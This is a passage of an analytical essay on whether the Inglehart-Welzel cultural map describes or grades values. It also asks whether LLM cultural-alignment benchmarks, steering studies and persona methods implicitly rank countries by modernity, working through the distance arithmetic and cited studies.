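Better tests would be easy to run. Researchers could shuffle movements between countries instead of between periods, which would show whether a model distinguishes Germany's history from Colombia's. They could also prompt the model with a year but no country, or with an invented country, such as Karsenia, in 2000 and again in 2020. Because Karsenia has no history to recall, the model would have to be supplying the trend if its answers still moved up and to the right.

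## Whether the map describes values or grades them

A country that moves up and to the right on the map has changed in the direction that Inglehart and Welzel predict. This movement does not by itself show that the country has improved, though some of the map's publishers write as if it did.

### Three ways to read the same two points

Sweden is at the upper right of the map and Jordan at the lower left. One can take this to mean at least three things:

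- **Description:** Swedes and Jordanians answer the ten questions differently.
- **Prediction:** if Jordan becomes richer and safer, Jordanians' answers will move toward the Swedish ones.
- **Judgement:** it would be morally better if they did.

The description doesn't imply the prediction, because countries can differ for reasons that growth won't remove, as the invented countries A, B and C in the previous section do. The prediction doesn't imply the judgement either. Average body weight also tends to rise as poor countries grow richer, and an epidemiologist can forecast this without recommending it.

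Inglehart and Welzel argued in their published forecasts only that cultural change is roughly predictable, and they expected political leaders and unusual events to cause some errors. Anyone can check those forecasts without deciding whether Sweden's position on the map is good. A devout Catholic could accept the whole theory and see the map as a chart of decline. The Center for Transcultural Studies' *Alternative Modernities* makes the same point about theories that describe modernity as a loss of old beliefs, whether caused by city life or by science. People who agree that the loss has happened can welcome it or call it a disaster.

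The *teleological reading* treats the map as a route with a destination, so that some countries are ahead and others behind. "Ahead" could simply mean "earlier", but the idea goes back to an older theory of social evolution. *Dilemmas of development discourse* (Nederveen Pieterse, 1991) describes how that theory had one direction for all societies and regarded peoples at supposedly earlier stages as "contemporary ancestors". The phrase implies that those peoples will follow the same path, and it is hard to use without ranking them.

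### From movement to moral progress

On 17 February 2023, the World Values Survey Association released a new version of the map with a one-paragraph notice. The notice first describes the two dimensions and the stable positions of countries relative to one another, then the movement toward the upper right that comes with prosperity. Its last sentence begins with "Hence" and concludes that humanity as a whole is "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression".

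The text before "Hence" gives no reason to think that secular or self-expressive values are better. A charitable reader could take "moral" to mean only "about morals" and "progression" to mean only a sequence, as in the progression of a disease. The conclusion would then follow, but it would only repeat the previous sentence.

That is probably not what the Association meant. Ten days later, Welzel's university, Leuphana University Lüneburg, announced the same map in *New World Values Survey* (2023), under a headline that includes the words "Positive moral development continues". The press office may have chosen those words, since the statement it quotes from Welzel is only about movement. But in his TEDx talk *Moral progress*, Welzel says the same change has brought out "our better moral qualities".

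The press office also named Egypt, Morocco and Qatar as examples of traditional and survival values, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway as examples of secular-rational and self-expression values. Under that headline, the list reads like the top and bottom of a ranking.

"Humanity as a whole" is also a stretch as a description of movement on the map. Most of the 40 countries in the previous section drifted toward the upper right, but, as Inglehart noted, more people than ever hold traditional religious beliefs, so the trend across countries can differ from the trend across people.

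The claim of moral progress is weakest for the vertical axis. In Inglehart and Welzel's own theory, industrialization makes authority secular without weakening it, so a country could rise a long way on the map while its government became much more brutal. If the theory supports a claim of moral progress at all, it does so only for the horizontal axis.

### The names of the poles

The names of the axes make it easier to treat movement along them as progress. "Rational" suggests that the other end of the vertical axis is irrational, but none of the five questions used for that axis tests reasoning. A person may believe in God after years of thought, or be indifferent to religion because their parents were.

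The term "secular-rational" comes from Max Weber's distinction between traditional authority and rational-legal authority, which rests on rules and offices. It suits Inglehart and Welzel's claim about how the justification of authority changes, but few people who see the map will know this background.

The problem with "traditional" is instead that the word is too broad for an axis about religious and national tradition. Confucian ethics gives great weight to duties toward parents and rulers, yet the Confucian countries are among the most secular-rational on the map. A Japanese family can keep its ancestral customs and still score as highly secular-rational, provided God is not important to them.

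The label "survival" implies that respondents distrust strangers, put order first and disapprove of homosexuality because of insecurity. That is the theory's hypothesis, and a label should not assume it. One of the two strongest correlates of this pole in the Denver memo, dissatisfaction with household finances, fits the name well. The other, the opinion that men make better political leaders, has no obvious connection with survival unless one already accepts the theory, and many rich and safe people have held it.

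Replacing the axis names is one way to see how much they contribute. Suppose the vertical axis ran from "faith and loyalty" to "detachment", and the horizontal axis from "order and duty" to "permissiveness". Every country would keep its coordinates, but Sweden would be described as extremely detached and permissive, and few people would call movement in that direction moral progress. These names are slanted too. A fairer alternative might start from the Association's own description of the horizontal axis as freedom from obligations to kin. Many readers who approve of "self-expression" might hesitate over "fewer obligations to one's family".

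Later names are no more neutral. *Do Moral Capacities Change With Improving Living Conditions?*, a summary of Welzel's research, calls the two poles of people's mindsets "submissive instincts" and "emancipatory drives", and people would find it difficult to apply the first term to themselves.

### Distance from a standard

Sokolov criticizes what the scores measure as well as the names. He questions both the reflective and the formative reading of emancipative values, and concludes that the index measures how far a country's answers are from the standard of a liberal and equal society, an ideal that Welzel and Inglehart acknowledge. He calls this "essentially normative measurement".

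The arithmetic shows what he means. Put each of the twelve answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most emancipative answer, and call a country's average answer to item $k$ $a_k$. The score and its distance from the ideal are

$$E = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} a_k \qquad 1 - E = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} (1 - a_k)$$

A country with a score of 0.4 is therefore 0.6 from the liberal standard and 0.4 from the opposite standard, a society that prizes obedience and gives men priority over women. Someone who admires that society could use the same scores to rank the countries in reverse order.

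The values of the index's designers thus influenced which items they chose and which end they called the ideal, but one can measure a country's distance from an ideal without endorsing it. A bishop and an atheist, for example, could agree on how closely each country's people follow Catholic teaching. Sokolov allows for this, and he finds Welzel and Inglehart quite convincing when they argue that a measure of distance from an ideal can be meaningful if it is strongly associated with other important things.

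He calls growing trust, tolerance and democratization desirable, and writes of "moral evolution" himself. But he also describes the ideas of political liberty and permissive parenting behind some of the other items as Western-centric, which is a problem for a universal standard.

The argument applies less directly to the map than to the emancipative index. The map's coordinates show how far a country is from a point near the world average, and no corner serves as the ideal. Anyone who uses the map to grade countries has to add a standard, as the Association did in its notice.

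### An exam, or a medical examination?

Rudnev made the complaint more sharply in 2016, calling the formative approach "authoritarian" because researchers declare that a concept exists everywhere without testing it. When a country's answers do not fit together, he wrote, they conclude that its people are not yet mature enough to have the concept. Applying an idea from one culture to others without testing it makes it a norm. He also noticed that Welzel and Inglehart call a country's score on emancipative values its "performance", as if it were a test result.

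The remark about maturity is Rudnev's paraphrase. The underlying claim, that answers are more coherent in technologically advanced societies, is testable and less insulting, but it still implies that every other pattern is an early, incomplete version of the one found in rich countries.

The comparison with an exam is partly fair, because someone decides in advance which answers earn points and marks everyone by the same key. But survey respondents have not agreed to that key, whereas students usually accept that theirs is right, or at least want to know what is on it.

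Welzel dismissed the charge as absurd in a reply that Rudnev published. He argued that if scientists had to avoid normative theory, medicine would no longer be allowed to define health.

This defence is correct about normative concepts in general. Researchers who study poverty or welfare also use ideas with values built into them, and their work would be pointless otherwise. But the defence addresses only half of the complaint. Rudnev also objected that nobody had tested whether the concept applies everywhere, and a normative concept still needs that kind of test.

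A further difficulty with the analogy is that an illness is separate from the patient's opinion of it, whereas a values survey measures the opinion itself. A man with tuberculosis has it whether he approves or not. Ranking countries by health also seems harmless because nearly everyone, of any religion or politics, would rather not be in pain, disabled or dead at forty. But a survey respondent scores low on values *because* he rejects the standard, so calling the low score a deficiency counts his disagreement as evidence against him.

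Medicine has not always had this agreement. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A psychiatrist in 1960 could have defended this by saying that medicine must be allowed to define health. Critics had to argue about what makes something an illness, and in particular whether a difference counts as one if it doesn't in itself cause distress or impairment. Research on gay people's lives helped, but only once psychiatrists had some idea which findings would matter.

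Welzel's analogy between values and health holds only if people with very different outlooks would agree, at least on reflection, that the emancipative answers are better for them. Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis could strengthen the analogy by explaining how they might come to agree. If nearly everyone wants freedom but puts urgent needs first, a low score might be a symptom of hardship, and people with low scores would endorse the emancipative standard once they were safe.

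This is the most promising version of the analogy, but it depends on two further claims. The first is that the prediction is true, which the evidence in the previous section leaves open for much of the world. The second is that what people want when they are safe is a better guide than what they want in hardship. That seems plausible for wants that come from fear or desperation. It is less obvious for family loyalty or willingness to make sacrifices, which comfortable people may have had less occasion to learn.

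Welzel's other test, that two scores are equivalent when they lead to the same outcomes, does not supply the missing agreement, because someone still has to say which outcomes are good. In its notice, the Association lists smaller families, along with wealth and long life, among the changes that bring self-expression values. A person who considers falling birth rates a disaster could cite the same link between smaller families and self-expression values as a reason for alarm.

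### The older dispute over "modern"

Social scientists argued about whether "modern" describes a society or praises it long before anyone drew the map. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scholars, with generous government and private funding, wrote a great deal about how the new states of Asia and Africa would modernize. Tipps (1973), in *Modernization Theory and the Comparative Study of Societies*, reviewed their theories and concluded that the concept of modernization was too flawed to fix.

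Some theorists used "modernization" to mean a single process such as industrialization, and Tipps pointed out that the word then adds nothing. Most defined it by its goal, as the passage from "traditional" to "modern" society. Tipps argued that they took this goal from an idealized picture of the West, especially the United States in a prosperous and self-satisfied period, and then judged other nations by how close they had come to it.

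He acknowledged that a theory with a biased origin can still be true, that a socialist could write an equally partisan version, and that any replacement might have biases of its own. Bias gives critics a reason to look for certain errors, but they still need evidence that those errors exist.

Tipps argued that modernization theorists looked for causes inside each society and neglected conquest, colonial rule and trade. They called everything that was not modern "traditional", which put empires, kingdoms and tribes with little in common into one category. He also objected to their expectation that modern traits would appear together, because people can use transistor radios to spread traditional values, modern medicine can deepen poverty by speeding up population growth, and a modern army can serve a reactionary regime.

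If modernization can happen with some of its parts missing and others replaced, it is unclear what the word refers to. Tipps concluded that the most important things it refers to are "normative, not empirical". He thought scholars were using it to separate the changes they considered progressive from the rest. He wanted to abandon the concept but admitted that nobody yet had a replacement.

Inglehart and Welzel avoid much of this criticism. Their measure is specific, with ten questions and a published formula, and they test the association between wealth and values. They also let the two axes change at different times, so the changes they describe need not all happen together. Their model allows for the effects of communist rule and, through the cultural zones, some of the effects of empire, but not for present-day trade or dependence. Tipps's point about the leftover category still partly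 applies, because the lower half of the map combines Catholic, Muslim and African traditions with quite different obligations. His remark about "progressive" changes fits the 2023 notice almost perfectly, but by his own rule this is not evidence against the survey results.

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt kept the concept of modernity but rejected the idea that modernizing societies converge on a single form. In the essay that opens *Multiple Modernities*, a 2000 issue of the journal *Dædalus*, he follows Weber in dating modernity from when people stop taking the social order as God-given. They begin to argue about how to remake it and reach different results because they draw on different traditions and experiences. Eisenstadt accepts that there are general trends, including urbanization, mass education and more individualistic attitudes. But the institutions that grew out of them vary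 greatly, and the first big departures from the European pattern came in the Americas, within Western civilization.

Eisenstadt's examples are a problem for anyone who equates "more modern" with "better". He counts fundamentalist movements as modern, even though they reject the Enlightenment, because they try to remake people and whole societies through political action, as the Jacobins of the French Revolution and later the communists did. He also says the Holocaust happened at the very centre of modernity and showed its destructive potential.

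A fundamentalist revival would probably lower a country on the map, since more people would call God very important. Anyone reading the map as a path of development would see a return to tradition, while Eisenstadt would see a modern movement that uses traditional language. Answers to the ten questions can't show which reading is right, because interviewers ask how important God is but not what kind of society respondents hope to build in God's name.

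Eisenstadt's account is flexible enough to count liberal democracy, communism, fascism and fundamentalism as modern, which makes it hard to name a society today that is not. He concedes that the limits of modernity are very difficult to state. Tipps's complaint about vagueness applies to him at least as much as to Inglehart.

Björn Wittrock, a political scientist writing in the same issue of Dædalus, criticizes how scholars who expect all modern societies to converge use the United States as a measuring rod. When another country turns out to be different, they say that it will catch up later. Inglehart and Welzel do not treat the United States as the standard, since they place it only halfway up the map. But the upper right corner can serve the same purpose, and because their theory allows for time lags of several decades, it is easy to say that a country that differs will catch up later.

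### What a moral ranking would need

None of this makes it wrong to rank values. Many people believe that a country that leaves gay people in peace is better than one that imprisons them, and they don't see this as a matter of local taste. In his talk *The Progress of Liberalism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that human values have progressed over time, mostly through what he calls liberalization.

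The best argument for this view, as it applies to the map, is probably that a tolerant society lets its conservative members live by their own rules, while an intolerant one does not give the same freedom to its gay members or to a daughter who would rather choose her own husband. The values also seem to be linked to support for democracy, more trust and less violence, according to research that Sokolov cites.

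This is a strong argument, at least about what the law should permit. It rests on the premise that people are entitled to run their own lives if they do not harm others. No survey can establish that premise, because the number of people who agree with it does not determine whether it is true. Slavery was just as wrong when most people accepted it. Surveys can help test the argument's factual claims, such as whether tolerant societies are less violent.

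The argument also covers only some of the ten questions. Here is what one would have to believe, in addition to the survey results, to call a move up or to the right an improvement:

| Answer that moves a country up or to the right | What one must also believe to call it better |
|---|---|
| God is not at all important | Religious faith is mistaken or does harm |
| Not at all proud of one's nationality | National pride does more harm than good |
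| Abortion is always justifiable | A fetus never has a claim that outweighs the woman's choice |
| Homosexuality is always justifiable | Adults may live as they like if they harm nobody |
| Most people can be trusted | The people in question deserve it |
| Has signed a petition | Taking part in politics is good, whatever the petition is for |
| Very happy | Hardly anything, since almost every moral view counts happiness as good |

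The asymmetry works well for homosexuality but fails for abortion, because people who think a fetus has a right to life deny that the choice affects only the person who makes it. It also gives no support to the first row. A liberal defends the freedom to be religious or not, but a country rises on the map when its people care less about God, even if they were tolerant believers before.

Ranking by position would also leave no room for moderation. On the vertical axis, "not at all proud" always scores higher than "not very proud", and "always justifiable" higher than "usually". Many people who welcome some movement in these directions would not want to reach the extremes.

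Someone who approved of all ten directions would still need to decide how much each one matters. The map's weights don't help with this, because they reflect only which answers tend to occur together. Acceptance of homosexuality and signing petitions are almost equally correlated with the horizontal axis, so more petition signing can offset a good deal of intolerance in a country's score on that axis.

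## Whether alignment scores rank cultures by modernity

Calling the upper right corner of the map better requires moral premises in addition to the survey results. But an alignment score could rank countries by modernity through its arithmetic alone, even if nobody considered modernity better. A score does this if countries farther up and to the right systematically get better scores, which researchers can test. The result may differ between kinds of score, since researchers use the two axes in several ways.

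### The case for the defence

Johnson reads the map as "a relational field rather than a ranking". On this reading, the distance between two points shows how similar two sets of values are, and the axes don't measure progress or development in any normative sense. Johnson's benchmark is not meant to grade nations or endorse any set of values, according to its model card.

The distance formula suggests that alignment scores don't rank cultures by modernity. The distance between Sweden and Jordan is the same in either direction, and turning the map upside down would leave every distance unchanged. A model is compared with each country separately, so it gets a perfect score for Jordan by answering as Jordanians do. Tao and colleagues call the distance "cultural bias", so GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 units from Jordan counts as a fault in GPT-4o.

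Johnson's results for single questions show that a distance score need not rank countries from conservative to liberal. The benchmark compares the probability that PaLM gave each answer with the share of people who chose it in each country. PaLM was close to the United States on whether abortion is justifiable, and farther from both the Netherlands, where most people accept abortion, and Nigeria, where few do. Ranking countries by their closeness to PaLM on this question would therefore put liberal and conservative countries together at the bottom.

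Johnson is less neutral when explaining countries' positions on the map. He or she links the United States' position, to the left of Australia and the Nordic countries, to declining democracy ratings and worries about healthcare, and stresses that self-expression values correlate at 0.83 to 0.90 with indices of democracy. These claims may be reasonable, but they make a position on the left of the map look like a sign of a problem.

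### How one fixed point puts countries in order

The defence is right about the formula, but it does not account for what happens when researchers measure every country from the same point, as they do when the prompt names no country. If the model is near one edge of the map, the countries closest to it are the ones on that side.

Let $m$ be the arrow from the centre of the map to the model, and $c$ the arrow from the centre to a country. The squared distance between the model and the country is

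$$d^2 = |m - c|^2 = |m|^2 - 2\,m \cdot c + |c|^2$$

The term $|m|^2$ is the same for every country. If all countries were equally far from the centre, $|c|^2$ would be the same too, and the order would depend only on $m \cdot c$, which grows as a country lies farther in the model's direction. Real countries are not equally far from the centre, so it helps to split each country's position into two parts. Let $s$ be how far the country lies in the model's direction, and $t$ how far it lies to the side. Then, exactly,

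$$d^2 = (|m| - s)^2 + t^2$$

When $t$ is small compared with $|m| - s$, the distance is roughly $|m| - s$. A country one unit farther in the model's direction is then about one unit closer to the model.

Nguyen and Ahmad give (3.35, 0.50) as the average position of the GPT models in the original study. The constants in the map's formulas put the average respondent at (0.38, −0.01), which can serve as the centre. The arrow from the centre to the model is therefore (2.97, 0.51). It is 3.01 units long, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.99, 0.17), so

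$$s = 0.99\,(x - 0.38) + 0.17\,(y + 0.01)$$

One unit of self-expression counts for almost six times as much as one unit of secularism. The table applies this to five invented countries.

| Invented country | Position | $s$ | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far upper right | (2.8, 1.7) | 2.67 | 1.32 |
| Right | (2.2, 0.6) | 1.90 | 1.15 |
| Lower right | (0.8, −1.5) | 0.16 | 3.24 |
| Upper left | (0.0, 1.5) | −0.12 | 3.50 |
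| Lower left | (−1.5, −1.5) | −2.11 | 5.25 |

The country in the lower right is three units more traditional than the one in the upper left, but it is closer to the model because it is 0.8 units more self-expressive. The approximation fails only for the two countries nearest the model. The one in the far upper right has the higher $s$ but is farther from the model, because sideways distance matters more at close range.

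### The order in the published distances

Tao and colleagues' distances for GPT-4o mostly fit this pattern, with Finland closest and Jordan farthest. Taiwan is much more secular than Uruguay, but Uruguay is farther to the right on the map and was closer to the model (about 1.57 units, against 2.40 for Taiwan).

The countries farthest from the model also change as expected when the model's position on the map changes. The secular-leaning GPT-4o was farthest from Jordan, Libya and Ghana, whereas GPT-4, near the global average on the vertical axis, was farthest from Jordan, Moldova and Tunisia. Moldova is at the left edge of the map but well above Jordan. Being fairly secular brings a country like Moldova closer to a secular-leaning model but makes little difference to its distance from a model without that leaning.

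The approximation fails at the top of the list, as it did with the invented countries, because some countries lie beyond GPT-4o on the map, and the more "modern" they are, the farther they are from it. Sweden is farther up and to the right than Finland, so a ranking by modernity would put Sweden first. GPT-3.5-turbo was 5.14 units from Jordan and GPT-4o was 4.10, so the two models must be at least 1.04 units apart. Sweden was only 0.24 units from GPT-3.5-turbo, which puts it at least 0.80 from GPT-4o. Finland, Andorra, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Luxembourg were all closer to GPT-4o than that, so they rank above Sweden in alignment with GPT-4o.

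The reference point used in the derivation may also be too far from the centre. A model's average distance from a set of countries is at least its distance from their average position. The original study's average distances for the five GPT models have a mean of 2.71, so the average GPT position should be at most 2.71 units from the average country. The reference point is 3.01 units from the centre. Both figures could be right only if the average country were somewhat to the right of the average respondent, which seems unlikely because the surveys cover Europe so heavily.

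How much this matters depends on how strongly a model's distance from the centre affects the order. Suppose the countries form a round, bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each axis. The correlation between $s$ and the squared distance is then

$$r = -\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{|m|^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 1.1 map units, within the range guessed earlier, the correlation is −0.94 for a model 3.01 units from the centre and −0.91 for one at 2.4, so the order is nearly as strong if the reference point is half a unit too far out. For a model at the centre, the correlation is zero because countries in every direction are equally likely to be close.

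One can also ask how closely this order follows wealth. The rough estimate in the section on the two axes put the line that best tracks GDP per person at 26 degrees above the horizontal. The GPT direction is at about 10 degrees. With the same assumptions, $s$ has a correlation of about 0.83 with GDP, which implies a correlation of nearly −0.8 between GDP and the squared distance from the model. (The GDP figures come from 64 countries around 2000, so this is only a guide.)

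The charge is therefore largely correct for GPT models when the prompt names no country. Ranking countries by their closeness to these models gives roughly the same order as ranking them by self-expression values or by wealth. But this order depends on the models' positions on the cultural map. If a model answered like an average Jordanian, the same formula would put Jordan first and the Nordic countries near the bottom.

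### Other models give other orders

The direction can be very different for other models. The table below shows the directions calculated from the positions that Nguyen and Ahmad and Johnson report, using the same centre. A negative weight on secularism means that, of two countries with equal self-expression, the more traditional one tends to be closer to the model.

| Model | Distance from centre | Weight on self-expression | Weight on secularism |
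|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 0.91 | −0.42 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.18 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.22 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| PaLM-62B, one wording | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| PaLM-62B, corrected | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

All these models are to the right of the centre, so their weights on self-expression are positive. The weights on secularism are less consistent. The order mainly follows secularism for Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, while the scores for Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini, Phi3-Mini and Qwen2.5-7B favour traditional countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lies almost exactly in the direction of the wealth line, but it is so close to the centre that its distances would follow that line only loosely.

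The two rows for PaLM show that the method of measurement can also change the order. When Johnson used a single wording of each question, the direction was mostly toward self-expression. When Johnson averaged over 6 to 20 wordings and corrected for PaLM's tendency to favour positive answers such as "very important" whatever the question, the direction was mostly toward secularism. A list of countries by distance from the same model would then have ranked them mostly by secularism instead of self-expression.

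The tone of the prompt can have a similar effect. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, a combative tone moved models up by half a unit on average. The same shift in the GPT reference point would raise the weight on secularism from 0.17 to 0.32.

### When every country gets its own prompt

With cultural prompting, the model has a different position for each country, and the derivation no longer applies. The order can still survive in one case. Suppose that naming a country always moves the model a fixed share $k$ of the way from its default position $M$ toward the country's position $C$. The remaining distance is

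$$d_{\text{prompted}} = (1 - k)\,|C - M|$$

All distances shrink by the same factor, so the countries stay in the same order. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* describes a similar pattern in Gemma-4-31B. The model's default position was in the Catholic European zone, and when the prompt named a country, its answers consistently fell short of that country's position.

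GPT-4o behaved differently. Naming the country cut its average distance by about 35 percent. If every distance had shrunk by that share, Jordan would have ended up 2.66 units away and Finland 0.13. Instead, Jordan was 0.36 away and Finland 2.43, while Luxembourg went from 0.59 to 2.72. A ranking based on these distances would put Jordan far ahead of Finland.

Another test that named countries in its prompts also shows no ranking by modernity. In *EthosGPT*, Zhang (2025) had GPT-4 answer as an average person from each of 126 countries and territories, and measured the error on each axis separately. The error for the Confucian region was large on both axes, although the region contains some of the world's richest and most secular societies. Catholic Europe had the smallest error of any region on the horizontal axis but a moderate error on the vertical one.

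The Confucian region's poor results would make sense if models partly infer a country's values from its wealth. Such a model would place Japan too close to Sweden. Modernization theory would then affect the scores through these inferences, and the countries that fit the theory worst would score worst, whether rich or poor.

Zhang also uses the median regional error as a benchmark, so unless there are ties, four of the eight regions must always fail, however accurate the model is. The chart marks those four in red. It ranks regions by how well GPT-4 imitates them, not by how modern they are. The maps of signed error are more informative because they show whether the model made a country too secular or too traditional.

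### A judge that looks for secular replies

Some studies build a direction into the score. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots offer the range of replies that people prefer. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, such as help with writing or travel, participants chose among four replies. One was a standard reply from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three, with one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced.

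On the map's two dimensions, a secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, a balanced reply 0.5, and a traditional or survival reply 0. A person's score was the average of their choices, excluding any Llama replies they picked. GPT-4o judged 21 language models by comparing each model's own reply with the balanced one and scoring the model's reply 1, 0.5 or 0. GPT-4o's accuracy on the prepared replies was between 80 and 91 percent, depending on the language and the dimension.

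People in every country varied widely, but in English the models were almost all on the secular and self-expression side, covering only 41 percent of people's preferences. Swapping which end of the scale is called 1 would have given the models low scores instead of high ones, but the same people would still have been missing.

Zhang and colleagues treat the lack of traditional and survival replies as the problem to solve. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional reply only 15 percent of the time and a survival reply 30 percent of the time, averaged across models. Asking a single model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. The researchers used this method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons for training models to suit different people. If the project favours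 any values, it favours the traditional and survival values that models underrepresent.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41 percent by taking the lowest score of any model on each axis and counting everyone at or above both. This method counts a person far more secular than any of the models as covered, but not a person slightly more traditional than all of them. If they also excluded people above the models' highest scores, the figure could only fall, so the finding of narrow coverage still holds.

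Another possible problem is that GPT-4o itself leans toward self-expression, which may bias its judgments. It is unlikely to have mistaken many secular replies for traditional ones. If it had done so one time in ten, about a third of all sets of four would have seemed to contain a traditional reply, but only 15 percent did. It could more easily have missed traditional replies, which would make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, but missing one in five would not change the overall result.

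The researchers describe the vertical axis as contrasting an emphasis on "reason and social change" with religious and traditional beliefs. This description is more worrying than their numbers, since a judge using it might call a carefully argued religious reply secular because of its reasoning. A description that mentioned only religion, authority and national pride would avoid the problem.

### Steering a model along the axes

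*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* uses the axes to change a model's answers as well as to measure them. The method, *activation steering*, alters the numbers inside a model while it is working, without retraining it. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate everyday dilemmas with two possible choices, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and then picked the final set by hand. They recorded the model's internal activity for each dilemma together with its secular choice, and again with its traditional choice. The average difference between the two is a direction $v$, and they added a multiple of it to the model's internal state $h$:

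$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The paper calls the secular-rational and self-expression ends "positive" and the other two "negative". These labels are only signs, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the shift. The researchers chose $\alpha$ to bring the model as close as possible to the survey position of a target country, which was Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. Steering toward India succeeds when the model reaches India's position, so the score does not treat either end as better.

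Before any steering, the small model Gemma-3-4B fit the order, at 2.14 units from Denmark, 3.66 from India and 3.90 from Mexico. Combining steering with a prompt describing a typical person from the country reduced the distances to 1.63 for Denmark, 0.75 for India and 1.60 for Mexico. The order no longer held, because Denmark had gone from the closest to the farthest, by a small margin.

When the researchers combined steering with a prompt, they tried only values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6. According to their formulas, these values push a model toward the secular and self-expression ends, which is puzzling when the target is India. The prompt may have moved the model past India's position on the map, so that steering it back helped. Or the researchers may have reversed the direction for some countries without reporting it.

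The prompts' descriptions also appear to reverse the happiness scale. They describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although both countries report high happiness in surveys. This mistake pushes the prompted model toward the survival end.

Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for each unit of intended movement, depending on the model. The researchers compare this with a correlation of 0.474 between the two axes across countries. If the axes had equal spread, a country one unit higher on one axis would be, on average, about half a unit higher on the other. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but secularism and self-expression seem more tightly linked in the models than across countries.

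This may be the most direct way an idea of modernity enters the steering. A developer who wants a model to be more tolerant and trusting will also make it less religious, because the steering changes these traits together. That suits countries near the diagonal from Jordan to Sweden, but it suits Latin America much less, since many people there combine self-expression values with strong religious faith. A single steering direction cannot easily move a model to that part of the map.

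The researchers also checked whether the dilemmas favoured one choice. Two people and the model Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed 300 of them, and 296 passed by majority vote. But one person objected to the neutrality of 15 dilemmas, the other to none, and Claude to 25. Most of the four that failed the vote concerned religion, as one would expect, because a choice that seems practical to a secular reader may look like an attack on faith to a religious one.

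A survey of 65 Vietnamese respondents tested whether people's choices in the dilemmas matched their answers to the ten original questions. They matched well for the importance of God (a correlation of 0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). For trust the correlation was −0.30. The study reports this as support, but the dilemmas may measure trust backwards. If so, steering a model to be more "trusting" might move it the wrong way on one of the map's questions.

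### Personas matched to a population

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* aims instead to predict how a country's people will answer other survey questions. The researchers draw real respondents from the country, turn each one's answers to the map's questions into a short description, and ask a model to answer as that person. They then average the model's answers across descriptions.

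The score is the average gap between the answers a model predicts for a country and the answers people there gave, as a share of each question's scale. It does not use the map's axes or any other standard. A model that predicted more secular answers than Ghanaians gave would get a worse score for Ghana.

Without these personas, the models predicted British answers fairly well and answers from less represented countries, such as Ghana, much worse. That difference reflects how much information the models have about each country, though it could be mistaken for a ranking of the countries. The personas narrowed the difference, improving predictions most for the countries where the models had done worst. Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the personas and the questions, since how important God is to someone is a strong clue to how important religion is to them, which was one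 of the answers to predict.

The calibration also prevents a bias against countries with extreme answers. A model's simulated answers vary less than people's, and the usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. This pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent to answers 1, 2 and 3. The average answer is 1.12. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to about 69, 21 and 10 percent, and the average rises to 1.41. This shift would put both Jordan and Sweden at a disadvantage, because their answers are far from the middle on several questions. The calibration therefore includes a correction that keeps the average where it was.

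In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated personas from ten cultural characteristics, such as religiosity and trust, instead of trying to represent real countries. They created one persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations and had a model answer the map's questions as each persona. The resulting points slope downward to the right, so the more self-expressive personas tended to be more traditional.

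This is the opposite of the diagonal from Jordan to Sweden. The personas covered every combination of characteristics exactly once, so religious and trusting personas were as common as religious and distrustful ones. Secularism and self-expression evidently rise together across countries because of how real people answer, not because the map's formulas force them to.

Some researchers use the map only to sort people into groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) studies people's ratings of how harmful AI output is, and assigns each rater to one of the map's cultural zones by country of birth. The zones have no order, so this use of the map does not rank cultures. However, the study excludes raters born in countries it could not assign to a zone, including Cuba, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria.

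### How these papers describe the axes

A reader unfamiliar with modernization theory has little reason to see closeness to a GPT model as a sign of progress, so how a paper introduces the axes matters. Most of these papers treat the axes as settled facts about culture. Tao and colleagues call the map an established method, and *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* calls its dimensions validated. Greco and colleagues call them the principal dimensions of cross-cultural variation and leave out the theory of development behind them.

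By leaving out modernization theory, these papers avoid presenting cultural change as movement toward an endpoint, but they also leave out the objections to the axes. None of them, when introducing the axes, mentions that researchers disagree about whether the scores are comparable across countries. Johnson instead writes that reliability and validity checks ensure that the survey's measures are comparable across societies.

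Modernization theory is partly implicit in *EthosGPT*. Zhang associates the secular-rational end with acceptance of "scientific reasoning" and the self-expression end with post-industrial societies, though none of the map's ten questions is about science. Zhang's main argument is that the world needs a diversity of values as it needs a diversity of species, so he clearly does not intend a ranking. But the description still makes the secular-rational end sound more intelligent than the traditional end.

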